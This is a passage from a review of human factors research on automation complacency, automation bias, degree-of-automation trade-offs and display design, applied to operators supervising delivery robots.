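An operator who misses the stopped robot may have been busy with another one. A second operator may have had time to open the feed but seen no need to without an alert. A third may have opened the feed, seen the lane markings, and decided that the software must be right. Some operators may also feel that spotting stopped robots is now the software's job. These explanations can all apply to the same person on the same shift, but they call for different remedies. For example, displaying the evidence more prominently would do little for an operator who has already seen and dismissed it.

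The 1993 experiment strongly supports competition from other tasks as an explanation, since the same software and the same malfunctions caused hardly any trouble once the other tasks were removed. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built their account of complacency around this result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* proposes a model in which features of the automation, the person and the situation together determine how readily someone lets the checking lapse. Attention then drifts from the raw information towards other work. As long as the automation performs well, the lapse does no harm, and each uneventful hour makes the next lapse more likely. The cycle continues until the operator notices a failure.

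The model also covers operators who look at a display but take in little of it. An operator who is already sure that the stop is routine may glance at the feed out of habit and fail to notice the lane markings in the middle of the picture. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as novices and conclude that simple practice does not remove it.

Two of Skitka's findings fit less well with the idea that the aid freed attention for other work. The aided students tracked the target no better than the unaided ones, and they found the session no easier. Either they did not put the attention they saved to good use, or they saved too little for it to show.

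People also over-rely on automation when they have only one thing to do. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found automation bias in single tasks such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces. This seems to contradict the near-perfect detection of 1993, but the problems were easier to recognize in that task, which probably matters. The students in 1993 could see that something was wrong by looking at a gauge in the red zone, whereas someone reading a scan can study a faint shadow for a minute and still be unsure. People who are unsure give more weight to a machine's answer. An operator judging whether a cyclist will stop is closer to the scan reader than to the student with the gauge.

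### Never looked up, or seen and dismissed?

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the automation without consulting evidence that would have contradicted it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the contrary evidence and follow the automation anyway. A button press alone does not show which has occurred, so Skitka could not tell whether students who followed a wrong recommendation had looked at the gauges first.

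Skitka therefore ran three further studies in which nobody could overlook the evidence. In the first, 70 students read a scenario in which they were flying a twin-engined airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student then chose between the engines 18 times. The choices varied in how often the computer and the gauges were each said to be right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time) and in whether the nearest airport was close or far.

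Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, whereas it should be well above zero if people discount evidence that conflicts with automation. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. In a second scenario, 69 students were in a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about the oil pressure, and in a third, 61 students were in charge of a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. The averages were −0.01 and 0.04.

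Skitka concluded that students in the flight task followed wrong advice because they had not looked at the gauges, and that they fairly weighed the information they knew about. This is encouraging for designers, because it is easier to put neglected evidence where people will see it than to change how people weigh it.

The studies do not fully settle the question. An average of zero can hide opposite biases, and in the airliner scenario the students split into two groups, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges. The students also had no time pressure, and the description they read gave the reliability of both sources as percentages. Control rooms seldom provide such figures. An operator with a dozen requests waiting sees a green "clear to cross" label beside a dim picture of what may be a bicycle, and has to guess how far to trust each. People might weigh stated percentages sensibly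 and still give the label too much weight in that situation.

The kind of bias operators show may depend on how hard the evidence is to get. Skitka and Mosier, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that belief in the computer's superior judgement strongly predicted compliance when all the data were easily accessible. When information took effort to find, vigilance mattered more. If that is right, a better camera view would prevent many failures to look, and a larger share of the remaining errors would come from operators who looked but still deferred to the automation.

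The car and reactor scenarios also showed that a preference for action can look like automation bias. In the flight task, the aid usually recommended acting while the gauges implied that no action was needed, so a person who preferred acting to waiting would follow the aid for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, Skitka had the computer recommend action for half the students in the car and reactor scenarios and had the gauges indicate it for the other half. In the reactor scenario, students followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and followed the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated one.

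The preference for acting varied with the risk. Drivers favoured pulling over in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. Reactor supervisors favoured a shutdown more strongly when radioactivity might escape. Some of this is prudence, since a needless shutdown does less harm than a release of radioactivity, so even a fairly unreliable warning can be worth acting on. Some of the 3.92 wrong recommendations followed in the flight task may therefore reflect a preference for acting rather than deference to the software. An experiment with an aid that sometimes wrongly advises people to do nothing would help to separate the two explanations.

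### Whose job is it?

After the flight task, Skitka asked the students who had used the aid whether it had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly missed more events (correlation 0.44) and followed more of its wrong recommendations (0.66). Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate also made more of both errors (0.44 and 0.59). In a follow-up study, adding a second crew member to share the monitoring did not reduce errors, as one might expect if each person leaves the monitoring to someone else.

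However, the students answered these questions after the session, and those who had noticed themselves following the aid may have described that as handing over responsibility. Their estimates of the aid's reliability have the same problem. According to the labels in Skitka's table, students who thought the aid erred more often made fewer errors themselves (Skitka describes the opposite relationship in the text). But students who caught the aid missing an event learned from this that it misses events, so being vigilant may have led them to rate it as less reliable.

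One result is evidence against the idea that people over-rely on software because they think it is nearly perfect. The aid announced 94% of events, but the aided students estimated 81% on average, and they still followed about two thirds of its wrong recommendations. Their general opinion of the aid seems to have had little effect on how they responded to particular messages.

### When rare checking is sensible

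Calling any of this complacency assumes that the operators should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki objected that the experiments had not shown this, and wanted operators' checks compared with those of an ideal observer. Even an ideal observer misses some failures, and it misses more when each source needs attention less often.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an operator looks at a quiet robot every T seconds. Each look costs k, the robot gets stuck without an alert at a rate of λ times per second, and every second it stays stuck unnoticed costs h. On average a stuck robot waits half an interval before the next look, so:

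cost per second = k/T + λhT/2

The total loss is lowest when the time between looks is T = √(2k/λh). Suppose each look adds 5 units of loss (k), an unnoticed stuck robot adds 10 units a second (h), and the software misses one stuck robot an hour (λ). The best interval is then 60 seconds. If an update reduces the misses to one in a hundred hours, the best interval grows to ten minutes, and a stuck robot that the software misses will wait five minutes on average, even when the operator checks at the best interval. Problems that disappear on their own are even harder to catch. An operator who looks once a minute will miss five out of six abnormal gauge readings that last only ten seconds.

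Low detection rates alone therefore do not establish complacency. The objection becomes stronger as experiments become more realistic, because a sensible operator might decide not to look for a failure that happens only once in half an hour, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's study.

To answer Moray and Inagaki, experimenters have to set a penalty for each kind of miss and each second of neglect, and tell participants what the penalties are. They then have to work out the best schedule of looks and compare it with how often participants looked. Comparing two groups, as the 1993 experiment did, only partly answers them. The participants who caught 82% of failures show that better monitoring was possible, but it was worthwhile only if their tracking and fuel management did not suffer as a result.

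*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to the ways people can divide their attention in a multi-task flight simulation. According to the model, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people whose automation had constantly high reliability monitored at a higher cost than the others, which suggests real complacency. The first result is surprising because people usually defend rare checking by saying that failures are rare. That result presumably depends on the costs in the model, and the same behaviour could get the opposite verdict in a control room with different costs.

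### False alarms and misses

The kind of mistake an alert system makes affects whether people stop trusting its alarms or its silence. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a simulated drone along mission legs while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Earlier research, which they set out to test, indicated that false alarms make people less willing to act when an alarm sounds, while misses make them less willing to assume that silence means all is well.

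An operator who no longer assumes all is well when an alert is silent has to keep checking the raw information, which leaves less time for other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots tracked a target while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they responded to it less, but their tracking improved. The study concluded that designers can justify a higher rate of false alarms because misses appear to be harmful. Whether a robot operator would benefit from a more sensitive setting depends on how many false alarms it would add.

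False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. A needless alarm interrupts the operator, whereas a missed obstacle may go unnoticed unless the robot hits it. Earlier experiments therefore left open whether false alarms change behaviour because of what people infer from them about the system or only because people notice more of them. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. One aid was always right and several were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses, according to co-author Yamani's (2025) slides on the experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*.

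Misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts but changed behaviour in different ways. Participants acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and accepted its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. So the difference in behaviour remains even when people notice both errors equally well. Loss of trust accounted for the effect of errors on how people responded to alarms, but not for their effect on how people responded to silence. Perhaps participants learned how unreliable the aid's silence was without revising their general opinion of the aid. A trust questionnaire may therefore be a fair predictor of whether an operator will answer alerts, but a very poor one of whether the operator will look at a robot that hasn't raised an alert.

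A decision aid can err by giving wrong advice or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compares the two at the first failure after a long run of correct operation. It treats wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency. In Skitka's flight task, students followed wrong advice 65% of the time and missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce. In the follow-up study, teaching students about both errors reduced only how often they followed wrong advice. This result is hard to reconcile with Skitka's conclusion that both errors come mainly from a lack of vigilance, because students who had learned to look at the gauges more often should have caught more of the wrong advice and more of the unannounced events.

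### How reliable is reliable enough?

An unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid. They could in principle ignore it and do as well as before, so when they do worse, they must still be following it or spending time on it that they needed for the task. In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies of diagnostic automation, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that this happens below about 70% reliability, plus or minus roughly 14 percentage points.

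Designers often quote the 70% threshold without its margin of error. The data are compatible with a true threshold anywhere from about 56% to 84%, a range that includes the 80% break-even point estimated above from Skitka's results. The threshold should also vary with the task, because a fairly bad aid can help people who do poorly unaided, while people who rarely err gain little even from a good one. Overall reliability is a poor guide when the event is rare. The tip-over detector described earlier was far above the top of the threshold's range, yet most of its alarms were false.

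Most experiments on imperfect aids use error rates that no company would accept in a product. Yamani calls the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high, and describes a newer experiment on highly reliable automation that measures operators' workload and readiness to intervene. When errors are frequent, participants learn within minutes that the aid is poor. Operators of a system that fails once a month learn this slowly, if at all, so experiments with high error rates probably understate how much people come to rely on the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

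An unreliable part of a system can also make operators use a reliable part less. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. Working with a low-reliability drone made them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. An operator of a mixed fleet may therefore start double-checking the newest robots because an old one keeps raising false alarms, which leaves less time for the robots that need more attention.

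## Does more automation always reduce situation awareness?

An operator who has to press "go" before a robot crosses a street looks at the traffic each time. If the robots can cross unless the operator objects, they wait less and the operator has less to do, but the operator may stop following the traffic. If the software then sends a robot out in front of a van, the operator has to work out the situation from scratch while the robot is already in the road.

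According to the model in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The degree is higher when software also takes over deciding and acting. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder, and attributes much of the harm to lost situation awareness. Operators look less at a process that software handles for them, and they understand it less because they no longer choose the actions.

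### The out-of-the-loop experiment

In a 1995 laboratory study by Endsley and Kiris, students made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, until the system failed and they had to decide alone. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control the students had kept.

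Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of reduced situation awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone can approve a route without putting the facts together, which they would have to do to plan one. Their results encouraged the view that intermediate levels of automation are best, because they keep the operator involved.

Later results were less clear-cut. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared a range of automation levels on another laboratory control task. Situation awareness tended to rise with automation, and so did participants' reported workload.

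### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments from 1990 onward that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The original reports rarely gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it across experiments.

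| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The routine benefit is well supported, but the costs are less certain. The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only a change in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p values, to about 0.06 for breakdowns and 0.10 for situation awareness. Of the eleven experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four no effect and two a gain. Onnasch and colleagues also counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness, so this result is open to Dekker's charge of circularity.

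They found a much steeper trade-off in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects actions. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This is the best-known result of the meta-analysis, and designers often conclude from it that people should keep some part in choosing actions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both.

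The meta-analysis also includes few professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. Those four tested air traffic controllers, airline pilots and two groups of military personnel, one of which was new to the task. Three of these experiments measured situation awareness and none found a loss, but they were weak tests, since one had six participants and another had three in each condition. Without these three, the average tau for awareness goes from −0.29 to −0.40, so the evidence for a loss comes entirely from students doing laboratory tasks.

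### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model using data from a 2002 experiment by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Licensed operators worked in eight crews of three in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear plant. They used computerised operating procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from fully manual.

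Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system that lasted about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not move to its next step. The crew was supposed to close a block valve to stop the leak. A second disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the crew had to deal with the same stuck valve again.

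The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well crews handled the failure or on their workload. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The researchers measured it by asking operators after the scenario how important each of eight plant parameters had been and comparing their answers with those of experts, a method they call the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ).

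Jamieson and Skraaning do not think that a better version of the model would help. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from students with a few hours' training are weak evidence about a control room. Their paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, adds two other simulator studies. In a French one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting failure handling, awareness or workload, although most participants were engineers who worked alone. In the other, from 2009, automation took a plant from cold start-up to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and picked out 17 probable ones for experts to examine, but they concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

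They also doubt that "degree of automation" means much in a real plant. When they tried to check experts' classifications of six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment, they found that almost any classification was possible, depending on which automatic devices they counted and how.

### Which objections hold?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the study tested failures of the plant rather than of the automated aid. The procedure software never gave a wrong instruction, and software that helps crews manage faults might well help them manage a stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the valve stopped the automation from proceeding, and Endsley, otherwise a critic of the study, agrees that many real automation failures are like this. The objection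 still holds for failures in which the aid is wrong and keeps operating. For example, a robot that wrongly reports a clear road and drives out gives the operator no reason to look, whereas one that halts at the kerb does. The Halden crews never faced a failure in which the aid gave no such warning.

The criticism of the awareness measure is also valid. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, which is the kind of knowledge that methods such as SAGAT test. Crews also answered the questionnaire after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Skraaning and Jamieson later replied that no awareness measure is sufficiently validated for process control. They added that they had developed theirs as a cheaper successor to an eye-tracking method whose scores correlated with freeze-probe scores, but that correlation supports the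 eye-tracking method more than the questionnaire. Their complaint about double standards is fair, since the 2014 meta-analysis treated errors as evidence of poor awareness.

With only eight crews, the original experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this analysis at 0.94. This answers much of the objection, but power is calculated for an assumed effect size, so a smaller effect could still exist.

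Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that they did not measure routine performance, so they could not show whether crews did better at routine work but worse at handling failures. This omission matters less than Wickens and colleagues suggest, because the model also predicts that failure handling gets worse as automation increases, and researchers can test that prediction without measuring routine performance.

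The remaining objection is that operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the automation when it did more. Both trends were statistically clear. Jamieson and Skraaning say this could reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of it. Self-ratings are poor evidence of what someone knows, but these came from licensed operators and showed the opposite trend from the questionnaire on parameters. They are a reason to be cautious about the reported gain in awareness, but they do not show that awareness fell.

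### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the stuck valve grew into a wider one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it. They proposed separating three kinds:

- Elementary failures, in which the automation itself breaks, for example because it loses power or contains a programming error.
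- Systemic failures, in which something the automation depends on goes wrong, such as a sensor that feeds it false data.
- Interaction breakdowns, in which the design does not suit the people using it, for example because it hides the mode the automation is in.

None of the fifteen commentaries that followed argued that the failures researchers usually stage are realistic. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and found only two with systemic failures. Shayne Loft, who runs such experiments, added that failures in the laboratory usually come at random, so participants can learn only how often the aid fails. Professionals can often learn which conditions make it fail, such as snow, and watch more closely then. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much situation awareness experienced operators lose.

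Researchers agreed less about where to draw the boundaries of automation failure. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, preferred to classify failures by the mechanisms of human-automation interaction. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to include all the people and machines involved, while Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, thought the concept becomes less useful as the system's boundaries expand. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) is the most relevant to display design. It argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, because accidents also happen when the automation performs as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a definition covering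 every bad outcome would be very hard to turn into an experiment.

In her commentary, Endsley returned to the simulator study and argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few null results cannot refute it. She also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. By her count, 58% involved poor situation awareness or operators who were out of the loop. These cases are good evidence that experienced crews can lose track of what is happening, but they cannot show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out flights that went well.

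She also thought that crews would hardly be surprised by a stuck valve after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that some crews never found the right solution even when they had met the problem before. Randomising keeps practice from favouring one degree of automation, but crews would still find a fourth stuck valve less surprising than the first, and Wickens expects the greatest harm at the first failure.

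Endsley's explanation for the conflicting results on awareness is more useful than her criticism of the study. Automation can free attention, which people may use to learn more about the situation, but the gain disappears when other tasks take up that attention. She believed the Halden crews had no competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson denied this because the crews had to diagnose several developing problems at once. Her general account still fits the earlier findings on attention. The same software might improve awareness for an operator with one robot but reduce it for an operator with twenty.

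Other studies of nuclear procedures also disagree. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and lowered workload but reduced situation awareness. Yang and others had found in 2012 that participants reported the highest situation awareness with computerised procedures. A more recent experiment, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, studied workload and trust in novice students, so it does not help settle the disagreement.

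### What would settle it?

Wickens describes two experiments that come close to a proper test, though each lacks a different part of one. In one, students steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct trials, the line led straight into a table. The autopilot gave the best results when the line was right and the worst when it was wrong, while the guidance line helped somewhat when it was right and did little harm when it was wrong. This supports the lumberjack model, but only in the laboratory.

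The other experiment involved 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart and was always right until it directed one into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts at this first failure than when the aid was right. Those with an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes did much better at the failure and scored higher on SAGAT. But the experiment had no condition in which the automation only helped people assess the situation, so it could not show whether a higher degree of automation makes performance drop further when the automation fails. Wickens says that the full experiment has yet to be done.

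In that experiment, professionals would do their own jobs with at least two degrees of automation. The aid itself would fail, either by giving a wrong instruction or by not reporting a fault. Shortly before the failure, researchers would ask the crews about the system's current state, such as which valves are open. They would also measure the same crews' routine performance. Each crew could experience only one first failure, so the researchers would need many crews.

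Suppose 90% of crews catch the mistake with less automation and 60% with more. Researchers would need about 32 crews in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. With three operators per crew, the two conditions would require 192 licensed operators, compared with 24 in the Halden experiment. Timing how long crews take to notice the mistake could reduce this number, and several simulator centres could share the work.

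## How do maps, video and highlighting steer an operator's attention?

An operator can look closely at only one part of a screen at once, so the layout affects which hazards they see in time. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a crossing where a delivery robot is waiting for permission to go. Only the camera feed shows the cyclist. The map shows the robot as a dot beside the road, and the alert list shows the robot's request. A busy operator could answer the request without looking at the feed.

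### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

The four factors mentioned earlier that predict where an operator will look come from Christopher Wickens's account of visual attention, called SEEV after their initials: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. They give it as an equation:

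P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P is the probability of looking at an area. The capital letters stand for the area's salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each factor affects the person. In the NASA software, effort is the angle between the area and the point where the person is looking, divided by 90 degrees. Expectancy depends on how often things change in the area. Value is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to it, summed over all the tasks. Salience applies to events such as alerts. A change that doesn't brighten the display scores 1 and a flashing one scores 4, so a flashing alert can outweigh everything else until the person looks at it.

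The table applies the equation to the cyclist. The operator is looking at the alert list and has two tasks, avoiding collisions (importance 0.8) and keeping deliveries on time (0.2). The numbers are invented, all the weights are 1, and nothing on the screen is flashing.

| | Camera feed | Map | Alert list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the cyclist | Visible in the picture | None, unless the software has detected the cyclist | A request to cross, with no mention of the cyclist |
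| Effort | 0.50 (45° away) | 0.20 (18° away) | 0 |
| Expectancy | 0.33 (a quiet street) | 0.67 (moving dots) | 1.00 (frequent requests) |
| Value | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.30 |

The camera feed has the highest value and is the only display with evidence of the cyclist, yet it attracts the operator least. If looks were proportional to these totals, about 14% would go to the feed. Moving it to within 9 degrees of the list would raise its share to about 26%. A flashing border would attract even more looks, but only if the software had already detected something worth flagging. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, also warn that people can miss a salient alert, because their tasks and the rest of the display affect what they notice. For example, a red border stands out much more when it is the only one among twelve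 feeds than when six other feeds have one too.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that the model explained more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots of light aircraft looked at each area, and 75% in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. They then tested whether an extended version could predict what pilots miss. They pooled 25 studies in realistic flight simulators, in which pilots missed about a third of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. For six conditions, the predicted and actual miss rates correlated at 0.73 and differed by at most 14 percentage points. Six conditions are not many, and the researchers counted an event as missed if it went unseen for more than 7.5 seconds, a cutoff they chose because it best fitted earlier data. The model therefore seems a good guide to where people look but a rougher one to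 what they miss.

### Which way up should the map be?

On a north-up map, a robot driving south has its left on the operator's right. To steer it by hand, the operator has to rotate the map mentally. A heading-up map avoids this by turning to keep the direction of travel at the top, but the streets change position on the screen as it turns.

Anthony Aretz compared heading-up and north-up maps in a simulated flight task in 1991. The heading-up map matched pilots' forward view, but its rotation made it harder to learn the layout of the area. Pilots learned the layout more easily with the north-up map, but it took effort to relate that map to the forward view. Aretz also tried a north-up map with a wedge marking the part of the ground visible ahead, and this design kept most of the benefits of both.

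This result suits remote supervision well. An operator supervising ten robots has ten headings to track, so a shared map has to stay fixed. A wedge for each robot would show which stretch of street its camera covers. A heading-up map is probably better for an operator who takes over one robot and drives it.

The choice between an overview and a forward view involves a similar trade-off. In 1995, Wickens and Prevett compared viewpoints for aircraft navigation displays. A view from the aircraft helped people follow a path, while a view from outside it helped them understand where things were around it. The forward camera also cannot show a supervisor a van approaching from behind.

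### Showing map and video apart or together

When the map and the video are in separate windows, the operator has to look back and forth to match walls in the video to lines on the map. In 2006, Curtis Nielsen and Michael Goodrich had people drive simulated and real robots using either side-by-side windows or a single three-dimensional view that placed the video inside the map, in front of the robot. Video was sometimes more useful than the map and sometimes less, but the merged view generally helped people navigate more than the separate windows did. Each person drove only one robot, so the results provide little evidence about monitoring ten at once.

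Merging displays also adds clutter. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) describe a trade-off between the clutter of symbols laid over the outside view and the time it takes to look at a separate handheld display. The flight simulator studies show that this clutter can matter. Pilots with a head-up display, which projects flight information onto the view through the windscreen, missed 36% of unexpected events outside, compared with 27% for pilots without one. Those with the display missed events even though they were already looking in the right direction.

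### Predicted paths

A predicted path can help with projection, because the operator no longer has to imagine where the vehicle will go. A "highway in the sky" display draws the planned route as a tunnel on a cockpit screen, and the pilot flies through it.

In the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 55% of highly surprising events outside the window when they flew with such a tunnel, and 33% when they flew without one. A possible explanation, based on SEEV, is that the tunnel scores high on both expectancy and value because it changes constantly and matters a great deal for flying. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the events used across the experiments. In another experiment, however, pilots with a tunnel display were more likely than others to detect a change in the weather.

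Designers of a delivery robot could draw its path over the camera picture, which would keep the operator's eyes on the street. The operator might then miss fewer hazards, but the head-up display results suggest that they would still miss some. For example, a cyclist coming from the side starts outside the drawn path, where the operator has the least reason to look.

### Highlighting one target can hide another

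In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) studied highlighting with eight military participants and eight civilians. They sat in a room and searched hilly terrain shown on its walls for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. They wore glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display. For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a marker once the target came into view. Soldiers and the other mines had no cue.

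A nuclear device, which was never cued, sometimes appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and they made it contrast more strongly with the terrain than the other targets did.

Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones. But they found the nuclear device 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank, compared with 72% when it was near an uncued soldier. The usual explanation is attentional narrowing, also called tunnelling, in which the cue draws attention to one place and away from the rest of the scene.

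Another possible explanation is that participants stopped searching too early. Each search ended when the participant reported one object, so someone who quickly found the cued tank had less time to come across the device than someone still looking for a soldier. An operator who answers a highlighted request and moves on to the next robot would make the same mistake. The two explanations call for different remedies. A rule to check the whole picture before answering should help if people stop searching too early, but if their attention narrows, they may check it and still miss the cyclist.

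Participants were also more accurate at telling friendly targets from hostile ones when the marker stayed in a fixed place on the display than when it sat on top of the target. They had to judge this from the direction the target faced, which a marker on top of it could obscure. A box that software draws around a cyclist could likewise cover an arm stretched out to signal a turn.

Yeh and Wickens's follow-up paper, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), reports an experiment in which 16 military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for targets. Highlighting again helped them find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were right only 75% of the time instead of always. Making highlighting software more reliable may therefore make operators less likely to notice targets it doesn't highlight.

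Newer experiments have found weaker evidence of attentional narrowing. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) describes search experiments on a desktop screen, with an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. Cues made people faster and more accurate in all three, but wrong cues led many of them to choose the wrong object. Cueing both the general direction and the exact spot worked better than a single cue, but caused slightly more errors when the automation was wrong.

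In each experiment, people missed an uncued, high-priority target a little more often when the software highlighted a routine one. Across all three experiments, which included about 120 people, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the true increase in misses could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 10 percentage points. The 19-point loss found in 1998 is outside that range, although the tasks differed. The benefit of highlighting is therefore much better established than the size of any increase in misses of other targets.

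### Cues through touch

A cue can also reach the operator through the skin, which leaves the eyes free. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and researchers monitored a simulated car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it at 15 metres a second. Depending on the trial, they had four camera feeds, a vest with 40 vibrating points, or both. Each vibration indicated the direction of one approaching vehicle, and for drones also its height.

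The study measured situation awareness only through self-ratings, using SART. For the drone, the average score rose from 15.98 with video alone to 21.52 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. Scores for the car rose less, and participants did not report a significantly higher workload.

Participants also described how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but the paper does not report how accurate they were. The high scores with blank screens call for caution because the simulator triggered a vibration for every approaching vehicle. If it had left one out, a participant with only the vest could not have known. Participants felt better informed with touch cues, and these may still be useful if real sensors can supply cues that are nearly as complete. Testing whether vibrations draw attention away from other hazards, as visual highlighting can, would require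 an uncued event.

### Why people prefer realistic displays

Operators often want a display to look as much like the real scene as possible. Smallman and St. John (2005) argue in *Naive Realism* that this preference is frequently misplaced, because users and designers favour realistic displays even when people perform poorly with them. They trace the preference to everyday beliefs that seeing is simple, accurate and rich in detail, which would imply that a more lifelike picture is always easier to use.

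Earlier experiments by St. John, Smallman and others help explain when realistic displays hinder operators. Three-dimensional views helped people understand the shape of blocks and terrain, but flat views were better for judging relative positions because perspective distorts distances. A robot operator might use a perspective view to see that a ramp is too steep and a flat plan to judge whether a van will clear the robot.

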